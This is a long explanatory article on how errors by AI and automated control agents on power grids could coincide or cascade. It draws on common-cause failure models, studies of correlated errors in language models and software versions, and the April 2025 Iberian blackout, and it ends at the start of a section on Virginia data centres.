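# Cascading failures among AI agents that control power grids and other infrastructure

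## How a grid is kept in balance and what AI agents do in it

In a cascading failure, earlier failures cause later ones. Large blackouts usually develop this way. A transmission line drops out, its power moves onto neighbouring lines, and one of those overloads and drops out too. Automatic devices take part in almost every step because events on a power grid happen too fast for people to follow. For most of the past century, those devices followed fixed rules that engineers had written. Utilities and their suppliers are now adding software that learns its behaviour from data, and some of the newest runs on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. If many such programs act on one grid, an error by one may cause errors by others. Engineers can study the likelihood and potential damage of such failures largely by extending the methods they already use for ordinary blackouts. As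 of October 2026, there is no documented case of interacting AI agents causing a blackout. The evidence on this risk comes from conventional blackouts, simulations and laboratory experiments, and part of it applies only by analogy.

### Frequency, voltage and protective relays

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power plants and batteries have to supply at every moment what customers draw. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Large generators have heavy rotors that turn in step with one another and produce current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole connected grid. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and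 colleagues (2025) give 59.8 to 60.2 hertz as a typical range. They warn that any AI model on the grid must treat a drop of 0.2 hertz as a major event and not as noise.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through equipment, varies more from place to place than frequency does. A common limit is 5 percent above or below the nominal value. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage damages insulation. Operators control voltage mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without delivering net energy. Generators, capacitors and inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) can supply it. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so one region can have a voltage problem while frequency looks normal everywhere.

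A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one spot and triggers a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a preset threshold. If a tree touches a transmission line, relays at both ends typically disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second, before the fault current destroys equipment. Other relays protect the grid as a whole by cutting off blocks of customers when frequency falls to a set level, around 59.3 to 59.5 hertz in much of North America, to restore the balance between supply and demand. A relay responds to local readings and doesn't account for the effects of its action elsewhere. This is usually fine, but on a stressed grid each correct disconnection can push the next device over its own threshold, as happened with rising voltage in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

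People come into this late. The times below are rough and vary from grid to grid.

| Time scale | What acts | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to about 0.2 seconds | Relays disconnect faulty equipment; inverters adjust or disconnect | Engineers chose the settings beforehand |
| Up to about 30 seconds | The rotors' inertia slows the change in frequency; plant governors and fast batteries add or cut power | Engineers chose the settings beforehand |
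| Seconds to 10 minutes | A central program, automatic generation control, sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds | Operators watch |
| About every 5 minutes | A dispatch program recalculates the cheapest safe output of each plant | Operators can override |
| Minutes to an hour | Reserve plants start; power takes new routes; some customers may lose supply on purpose | Operators decide |
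| Hours to days | Markets, plant schedules and maintenance plans take shape | Planners, traders and operators decide, with software |

### What the N-1 rule covers

Operators plan for equipment failures using the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep running after the loss of any single major component, such as a large generator, a line or a transformer. Every few minutes, control-room computers simulate each loss on a list. If a simulated loss would overload other equipment, operators rearrange generation in advance so the grid could withstand it. After a real loss, the grid may be unable to survive another, and operators have a limited time, commonly about half an hour, to restore that ability.

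The rule does not guarantee that the grid will survive two unrelated losses within that half hour, although planners do study selected pairs, such as two circuits that share a tower. It also usually covers only equipment, not software. A program that steers 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each controls 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, but it is typically missing from the list of losses planners prepare for, which does include the reactor.

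### Four terms and one battery

Suppose a company owns a 100-megawatt battery, and its software decides every five minutes whether to charge or discharge. The software is a *control agent*, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions on infrastructure without a person approving each one. It is still a control agent if an employee watches a screen and can press stop, but not if an employee has to click "accept" before anything happens. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make the same distinction between a human "on the loop", who can override the system, and a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision.

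An engineer reviews each of the software's past decisions and finds that one in 10,000 was wrong. Its *per-decision error rate* is therefore 0.01 percent. At 288 decisions a day, the software makes a mistake roughly every 35 days. Most of these mistakes are minor, such as charging the battery for five minutes at a bad price, and nobody outside the company notices.

Then, on a hot evening when the battery should discharge, it instead draws 100 megawatts through a line already near its limit. The line heats up and sags into a tree, and a relay disconnects it. Its power shifts to two parallel lines, and the weaker one overloads and disconnects too. This chain of failures, called a *cascade*, leaves a town without power.

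Suppose one in ten such mistakes led to a loss of more than 100 megawatts of customer load. If the losses followed an exponential distribution, the chance of a loss exceeding a given size would fall tenfold with each additional 100 megawatts, so a loss above 1,000 megawatts would be a billion times rarer than one above 100. Very large losses are far more likely than that if the distribution has a *heavy tail*. A common example is the power law, in which the chance falls by a fixed factor each time the size grows tenfold. If that factor is ten, a loss above 1,000 megawatts is only ten times rarer than one above 100.

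### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

Some control agents follow fixed rules. These include relays, governors, automatic generation control and the dispatch program, which solves a stated optimisation problem. Engineers can work out beforehand what a fixed rule will do with a given input, but the result can still be bad if the input is wrong. ERCOT is the operator that manages about 90 percent of Texas's electric load. Its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most pricing anomalies in the real-time market to erroneous input data for the dispatch program. Some of these issues could stay undetected for more than six months.

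A learned policy is a mapping from measurements to actions, learned through training. The usual training method for control is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually adjusts its behaviour based on a score for each outcome. The policy is less reliable in situations missing from its training. Stewart and colleagues note that simulated training data often leave out edge cases that occur on real grids, and that simulation inaccuracies can accumulate to margins of around 10 percent.

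Language-model agents read text and call other software to act. Their flexibility makes them hard to test exhaustively. ERCOT lists scarce training data on power systems, missing safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles among their limits, and concludes that they are promising as supportive tools under expert oversight.

The word "agent" can refer to different kinds of software. A guide from Germany's energy agency uses it for cooperating rule-based components, while the country's information-security office uses it for software built on a language model, according to *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the German trade publisher Haufe. The article's own test is more useful because it classifies systems by whether they have permission only to read data or also to write it.

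### What is in use, by degree of authority

Most AI used on power grids makes forecasts or gives advice. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey of grid operators in which 70 percent used AI for asset management and planning, 54 percent for grid development, and 23 percent for daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it in advisory roles. CSIS says AI tools for electricity in the United States are at the pilot stage.

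ERCOT uses two learned forecasting tools, one for the charge left in batteries and one for large flexible loads, with forecasts from two hours to a week ahead. Language models appear in its review only as a possibility, for example to recommend emergency steps that an operator would take or reject. According to Stewart and colleagues, California's grid operator is piloting an assistant called Genie that reads outage reports and summarises their likely effect on the grid.

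Grid planners have been faster to adopt AI agents. Duke Energy's engineers use them to prepare interconnection studies, which test whether the grid can take a new plant or customer. Amazon's cloud division, which sells the service, claims that it cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Duke's engineers still make every final decision. Control rooms may get more help too. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

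Haufe describes two German pilot projects which show that an AI tool's name is a poor guide to what it is allowed to do. A research institute's "agent" for the control room can only read data. In a distribution company's planning department, a language-model tool requests missing documents by itself and copies what it finds into the planning data, and staff check the results. The planning tool is allowed to do more than the control-room agent, but it does not operate breakers.

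Market bidding affects the physical grid more directly. A bid is an offer to produce or consume power at a given price, and the dispatch program turns accepted bids into instructions. Bidding software can therefore change how much power is produced or consumed without operating any equipment itself. Stewart and colleagues list Fluence's Mosaic and Dexter Energy among the commercial products available in July 2025. The list is weak evidence that such software controls power in practice, because they don't report how many megawatts these products bid or how often a trader checks the bids first.

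Software is most likely to act without human approval when it controls small devices, because nobody could approve each setting of a million thermostats. The research institute RAND describes two applications that have begun to come online: one adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and the other moves consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's simulation of a bitterly cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Suppliers including GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken sell software that coordinates batteries, solar panels and vehicles. Some of this software learns, but much device control can run on fixed rules, and product descriptions seldom distinguish between the two. Itron, which makes electricity meters, is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, with voltage control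 among the potential uses. CSIS cites a Department of Energy projection that such pools of small devices could meet 10 to 20 percent of peak US demand by 2030.

Fixed rules still handle most switching and dispatch done without human approval. The main reported exception is at Entergy Louisiana, which Stewart and colleagues present as a successful case of closed-loop AI, where the system's output leads to action without a person in between. The system predicts transformer failures from smart-meter data, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. But the account mixes automatic rerouting with sending out repair crews and replacing transformers, and ordinary feeder automation has long rerouted power by fixed rules, so the learned part may do the predicting while conventional equipment does the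 switching. The system also operates on a local distribution network, not the high-voltage grid.

So AI agents have very little direct control today. Fixed-rule devices do nearly all the fast work. Learned software is widely used for forecasting. It probably also places bids and runs small devices in some places, and it may help operate switches on some local networks. None of the deployments above involves a language-model agent opening breakers or dispatching power plants on a live grid without approval. Utilities do not have to publish what their software is allowed to do, so this account could be missing some uses, particularly among small devices.

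### How the Idaho paper ranks the consequences

Stewart and colleagues also rated how severe the consequences would be if each use of AI went wrong. They considered eleven applications under ten kinds of attack or failure, such as false input data or tampered training, from a list by OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. They judged the results on nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, safety and cost. Predictive maintenance was rated lowest and fault location moderate to high. The highest rating went to autonomous grid control, in which AI changes protection settings and reacts to disturbances in real time. In their example, false frequency data makes a controller split the grid or reconnect a line when it should not.

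These are expert judgements without probabilities, and they focus more on deliberate attacks than on honest mistakes and interactions. The authors do list "synchronized responses destabilizing frequency or voltage" as an operational risk, and they warn that wrong decisions in protective relaying could lead to cascading outages. RAND's simulation results point in a similar direction. In thousands of runs of a model grid, overall performance began to decline as more of the operators had AI, partly because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves by operators that had it.

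The Idaho paper also rates the downside of not using AI. It rates this as high for fault detection and moderate for autonomous grid control, on the grounds that grids are becoming too complex for people alone to manage in real time. By these ratings, the case for using AI is stronger for fault detection than for autonomous control.

The Texas Reliability Entity added AI and large loads to the key risks in its annual assessment of the ERCOT grid, according to RTO Insider (2025). The pairing suggests that the concern is at least partly about demand from data centres. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cites "growing dependency" as a risk.

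Stewart and colleagues want people to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker. They advise utilities to start with an AI that recommends actions for a person to approve. They would allow closed-loop control of specific functions once the system meets clear criteria, such as a pilot in which 99 percent of its recommendations proved correct. Software with that record would make about three wrong decisions a day if it made one decision every five minutes.

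## Why a low error rate per decision does not limit the loss

Even an error rate of one in a million decisions, far better than that 99 percent standard, sets no upper limit on the damage a control agent can cause. An error rate is an average over single decisions, while the size of a blackout depends on how many errors happen together and how stressed the grid is at the time. A large group of agents makes a great many decisions, their errors can coincide, and one error can cause others. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other two.

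### The number of decisions

If each decision has error rate h, the chance that T decisions are all correct is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

An agent that decides once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. At an error rate of one in a million, it has a 41 percent chance of making at least one error that year. A group of 500 such agents makes 720,000 decisions a day and has a 51 percent chance of making at least one error on any given day.

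The formula assumes that every decision has the same error rate and that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Neither assumption fits a grid very well. Conditions are easy most of the time and hard on a few evenings a year, so errors tend to bunch. Bunching makes the share of days with an error smaller than the formula gives, which can look reassuring in a safety report. But the total number of errors per year is the same, so the days that have errors have more of them on average.

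### 500 agents with one shared cause

Those 500 agents make about 263 million decisions a year and about 263 errors. If the errors are independent, the average number in any one minute is 0.0005, and the chance of three or more in the same minute is about 0.0005³ ÷ 6, or 2 in 100 billion. With 525,600 minutes in a year, this would happen about once in 91,000 years.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each agent's errors come from a cause that all 500 share, such as a bad software update or a false reading in a common data feed. Each agent still errs once in a million decisions, but all 500 now err together in one minute out of every 100 million on average, or about once in 190 years. A *common-cause error* is one that several agents make at once because they share a model, setting, data source or supplier. Here, such an error is far more likely than three independent errors in the same minute,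 and it involves every agent.

| Share of errors from the shared cause | Errors a year | All 500 agents err together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 263 | Practically never |
| 0.1 percent | 263 | About once in 1,900 years |
| 1 percent | 263 | About once in 190 years |
| 10 percent | 263 | About once in 19 years |

Tests of one agent at a time would give the same error rate in every row. The 190-year figure is for a single fleet, and a continent may have many. With 20 fleets, each exposed at the 1 percent level to a cause shared only within that fleet, one of them would fail as a whole about every ten years.

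### The beta-factor model

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, a standard tool in safety engineering. The factor β is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from causes it shares with the other components in its group, and the remaining 1 − β comes from its own causes. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that, in this model, a component either fails alone or fails with the whole group.

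If two backup pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, both fail once in a million attempts. But if 10 percent of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once (β = 10 percent), the chance that both fail is about 0.0009² + 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Adding a third pump makes the first term negligible but does not change the second, so the chance of losing all the pumps stays above β times the failure rate of one pump, however many the plant installs.

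Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on common-cause failures, and risk studies of nuclear plants have found these failures to be the main reason that redundant systems become unavailable. The all-or-nothing assumption is crude, because a bad update might reach 300 of 500 agents before someone stops the rollout. The more detailed alpha-factor model gives a separate probability to each possible number of simultaneous failures, but it takes more data to fit.

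Nuclear regulators have that data. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates the factors for the US regulator from failure records through 2020. Nobody seems to keep a comparable record for control agents, so the 1 percent in the example is an assumption, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Federal Reserve staff members Nagaraj and Lee, derives a similar floor for losses in finance. It considers many agents that run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products depend. The average loss in the worst cases stays above a certain level however many agents join, because each new agent has the same exposure to the shared model's flaws. The result is mathematical, with illustrative numbers, and doesn't show how common such flaws are.

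### Separately written programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The case for its reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

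Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

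Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, estimates from the individual failure rates that this would have happened on 127 tests if the failures were independent. The expected number of tests on which three or more programs failed together was less than one, but the actual number was 704, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

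Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They cautioned that the programs were short and that there was only one task. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

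Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. More than half of those 48 made no errors in a million tests. Two or more programs still failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different languages and suppliers. The most common fault was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

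These two experiments may be the closest available evidence on software that rarely makes errors, which is the case that matters for a grid. However, they tested a calculation with a single right answer, not a series of control decisions.

### How often different language models make the same mistake

There is much more data on language models, because developers run hundreds of them on the same public tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent.

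Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This could matter a great deal for the 500 agents, because they all err together at a rate of β times h. If a better model has a tenth of the error rate but ten times the share of common errors, the large event is as frequent as before.

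*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

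Multiple-choice tests record whether an answer is wrong but not how far off it is. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, therefore asked 15 fairly small open models for numerical estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. Averaging 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent compared with a single copy. If the copies had shared no bias on each question, the error would have shrunk by 74 to 79 percent.

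N correlated answers are worth N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two errors. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 such answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. For two different models the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were worth 1.65. When copies of a model debated, their answers converged, but the error they shared did not shrink. An operator who saw 30 agents agree after a discussion would have little more reason for confidence than if one had answered.

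Adding more models to a majority vote does not eliminate errors if the models tend to err together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many models as Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) ÷ √ρ), where e is the error rate of each model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden factors behind their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs 10 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, the vote still errs about 3.5 percent of the time, whereas it would practically never err if the models' errors were independent.

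None of these studies measured control decisions, and their figures should not be used as values of β in the 500-agent calculation. The models were often wrong in these tests, sometimes on more than half of the questions, and nobody knows whether errors that occur once in a million decisions coincide more or less often than these did. The 42 and 60 percent figures also apply only when both models are wrong, so they don't give the chance of that happening. They are more useful for judging whether models err in the same direction, which matters because the errors add up when all the batteries charge at the wrong moment but partly cancel out when batteries err in opposite directions.

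The leaderboards also differed from a grid by giving different models the same question. A fleet of control agents is more likely to run one model with different local readings, which should make some errors less alike. But all the agents receive some of the same inputs, including grid frequency, market prices and often the weather forecast. So the tests support the general conclusion that buying from several suppliers reduces shared errors without removing them. They do not show how large the reduction would be on a grid, and they provide no evidence about fixed rules or learned policies that use no language model.

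### One error that causes the next

Agents whose errors have no common cause can still fail one after another, because the first error changes the conditions in which the others decide. If one agent charges a battery at the wrong moment, the voltage nearby drops. Other agents then receive readings that were rare in their training data, and their error rates rise.

Suppose that one error in a hundred disturbs the grid enough to raise every other agent's error rate to one in 500 for the next minute. Such an error happens two or three times a year, and the 499 other agents then make an average of one further error between them. This adds fewer than three errors to the yearly 263 and raises the measured error rate by about 1 percent, too little for anyone to notice in a test report. The *cascade coefficient* is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Here it is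 0.01 across all errors, but 1 for errors that disturb the grid.

The rates here are invented. Many people who study groups of agents support the general point, although they mostly argue for it rather than measure it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several agents, states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Something similar can happen within a single agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that early errors compound over every later step in long-range planning, where there is often no way to check whether a step was the best one.

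### What redundancy, checks and margins absorb

Grid engineers point out that the grid was built to survive mistakes. Suppose each of the 500 agents runs a 2-megawatt battery. A single error then shifts 2 or 4 megawatts, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in demand. Three errors at once would hardly matter either. The grid's margins absorb nearly all of the 263 errors a year, and the engineers are right about errors that are small, brief and independent.

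The grid may be able to withstand a common-cause error that makes all 500 batteries stop discharging at once. It would lose 1,000 megawatts, about as much as when a large reactor trips, and the N-1 rule already prepares it for that. But if the error makes the batteries charge when they should be discharging, the swing is 2,000 megawatts. The grid's spare capacity may also be unavailable in the half hour after another large loss.

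Checks can help even more, provided they are independent of what they check. A simple program that blocks 99 percent of the shared errors would turn one event in 190 years into one in 19,000. But if a false frequency reading causes the errors and the program uses the same reading, it may block none of them. A second language model is a doubtful checker because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well models judge whether answers are correct, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 89.55 percent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

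The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from the repeat of the 1986 experiment. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and had each group vote. Average failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. The gain is real, but more than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which two correct programs will always outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which programs failed together within each of the three languages. This suggests that voting removed the individual errors and left the shared ones.

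Redundancy has worked best against physical wear. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, duplicating parts that wear out independently can greatly improve reliability, but duplicating software does not automatically bring the same gains against design faults, since every copy contains them.

Two programs can also be useful without a vote if there is a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg that turn red whenever two separately written programs disagree. Nobody needs to know which program is right, because a stopped train is safe. However, if both programs make the same mistake, they agree and the signal stays green. A single battery can do much the same as the signals by holding its output steady or disconnecting. Five hundred batteries have no such easy option, because disconnecting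 them all at once would itself cause a 1,000-megawatt loss.

The lack of any documented blackout from interacting AI agents does not show that the agents fail independently either. If a hidden shared cause produced one blackout every 190 years on average, a decade without one would still have a probability of 95 percent, almost the same as if there were no shared cause. Experiments have the same limitation. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. An assessor who relies on independence therefore has to justify it by examining what the agents share, including their models, data feeds, settings and suppliers.

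## Listing the ways one agent's error reaches others

Agents can pass errors to one another even if they share nothing but the grid. A *coupling* is any path by which one agent's action or error changes what another agent does. An assessor has to list the couplings before estimating anything, because any coupling left off the list counts as impossible in every later calculation.

The assessor first lists every control agent, including relays, inverters, dispatch programs, battery software and the backup supplies of large customers. The list also includes control-room staff when they follow a fixed procedure, since whatever triggers the procedure also triggers its side effects. For each entry, the assessor notes what it reads, what it changes and what it depends on to run, such as a cloud database. There is a coupling from A to B if B reads something A changes or depends on something A can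 disable.

Two tables are enough to list the candidate routes mechanically. Table W has a row for each type of agent and a column for each quantity (local voltage, frequency, market price), with a 1 wherever the agent can change the quantity. Table R has a row for each quantity and a column for each type of agent, with a 1 wherever the agent reads the quantity. The matrix product WR gives the number of quantities through which each type can affect each other type, and the square of WR counts the routes with one agent in between. Twenty types produce 400 cells. Twenty of those cells describe how a type affects others of its own kind, as happens in a fleet of identical batteries, and these are easy to overlook.

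The assessor also records how quickly each effect arrives, what threshold it has to cross, and whether the receiving agent's reaction pushes the quantity further from normal or back towards it, because a count of shared quantities doesn't show whether an effect is large. Here is part of such a table for an imaginary region. Each row lists the effects of one type of agent on the types in the columns.

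| | Solar plants | Battery agents | Data centres | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solar plants** | A lost plant can raise voltage and trip others within a second | Frequency falls; batteries discharge | Voltage changes; backup supplies may start | Alarms set off a procedure |
| **Battery agents** | Sudden charging or discharging moves local voltage | All read the same price and frequency | Voltage changes | Power flows leave the schedule |
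| **Data centres** | Lost demand raises voltage | Lost demand raises frequency; a lost cloud service may stop the agents | Lost demand raises voltage at neighbouring sites | A sudden surplus of power |
| **Control room** | Line switching moves voltage; orders cut output | New output targets | Line switching moves voltage | New exports affect the control room next door |

Each cell of the table first describes in words how an error spreads, because a number is hard to check without knowing which path it describes. Real incidents are the best guide to what belongs in the cells. Once each cell holds the average number of failures that one failure causes, the table becomes an *interaction matrix*.

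### Physical coupling: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause. Specialists from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel, though ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) also lists one member each from the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

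The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power and voltage started to swing. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the report by Spain's grid operator, traces the first large swing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz that was producing about 250 megawatts, probably because of a fault in the plant's internal controls. That swing lasted nearly five minutes, and a slower one between Iberia and the rest of Europe followed at 12:19. Operators followed an agreed procedure by connecting extra lines, cutting exports to France and Portugal, and switching the direct-current link to France to constant power. Because voltage was dipping during the swings, they also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

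The procedure damped the swings, but each step also raised the voltage. A long line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy load and supplies it when it carries a light one, so spreading less power over more lines leaves a surplus. At 12:22 voltage was rising across Spain, though still within its limits, and the operators began to reconnect the reactors. They also ordered a gas plant in Andalusia to start up, which would have taken an hour and a half.

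The table below combines the panel's figures with the account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output | About 500 MW |
| | Small wind and solar units ramped down or disconnected | 208 MW |
| | Net demand on local networks rose, partly because rooftop panels tripped | About 317 MW |
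| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped and cut off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:21 | Iberia fell out of step with Europe; the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected; the system collapsed | |

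This cascade spread through rising voltage rather than line overloads. The power plants had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and the installation near Granada was absorbing 165 megavars of it when its transformer tripped. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage there rose from below 418 kilovolts to 424 after the trip. The loss also reduced the northward flow of power, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later the plants near Badajoz tripped, with the same two effects. The next six disconnections all came within 650 milliseconds.

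Many plants were poorly equipped to limit the rise in voltage. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. When a plant's output fell by half, for example because the market price had changed, its absorption fell by half too, even if voltage was already too high. Conventional plants did have to respond to voltage, but several of them absorbed less than the rules required. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, because staff had to switch each reactor by hand.

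The plants' relays then turned a high voltage into a cascade. Operating rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that level. Elsewhere in Europe the usual ceiling is 420 kilovolts. The panel also found relays with thresholds below the required ones, and relays that tripped at once when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Some relays may have tripped while the main grid was still within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that transformers between the main grid and the plants had adjusted to the earlier low voltage and couldn't readjust quickly enough, which left the voltage too high on the plants' side. Many plants also shared the substations that connected them, so one relay could disconnect several plants at once. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American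 research institute, reports that overvoltage protection disconnected such shared substations during the cascade.

The grid's last defence also contributed to the failure. As frequency fell, relays cut off pumps and then customers, as designed. But cutting demand raises voltage, and Red Eléctrica says this spread the problem into the north of the country.

### Why the N-1 rule did not prevent it

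The Granada loss was about a third the size of a large reactor, well within what the N-1 rule covers. But operators had 19 seconds before the next loss, not half an hour. An N-1 simulation also can't show that one trip will cause another unless the model includes the relay setting responsible, and at many Spanish plants the actual settings differed from the required ones.

The parties disagree about whether anyone broke the rule. In a statement with its report, Red Eléctrica (2025) blames "cumulative circumstances that far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". In the report, it counts the failures one by one and arrives at N-12. This count favors the operator because it treats a long run of generator trips as separate failures, although Red Eléctrica explains in the same report that each disconnection raised voltage and so caused others. A few initial problems that led to the rest would be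 much less surprising than a dozen unrelated failures.

Rouco (2026) makes the opposing case in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, a presentation of work that the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned. He notes that Spanish operating rules require the system to survive the loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation after a short circuit. He calculates that just before the blackout, the southern grid could lose only about 1,268 megawatts of renewable generation before voltage became uncontrollable. By his count, the first two losses totaled 1,085 megawatts, and the next one, near Seville, brought the total to 1,635. He estimates that the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts with five gas plants running in Andalusia, as there were two days later. Reversing the operator's line and reactor switching would have given a margin of 2,964 megawatts, but that switching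 had also helped limit the swings.

His clients own conventional plants of the kind that Red Eléctrica accuses of not absorbing enough reactive power, so both sides have a stake in who is blamed. The panel's findings partly support each side. Its simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but it also found that some generators had underperformed. An assessor can leave the question of blame open, because both accounts describe the same coupling, in which one plant disconnects, voltage rises, and another plant disconnects as a result.

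The devices in this chain were conventional relays, transformers, inverters with fixed settings, and reactors that people switched by hand. None of the panel's root causes involves an AI agent. The blackout is direct evidence that automatic devices can trigger one another through voltage. We can only infer that AI agents would do the same, but the inference is fairly safe for any agent that reads voltage and can disconnect a plant. Agents could also help, because the panel wants generators to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and an agent that did this well would push voltage back towards normal. In the table, both kinds of agent would have an entry under voltage, but with opposite directions.

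### Shared settings: the data centres in Virginia

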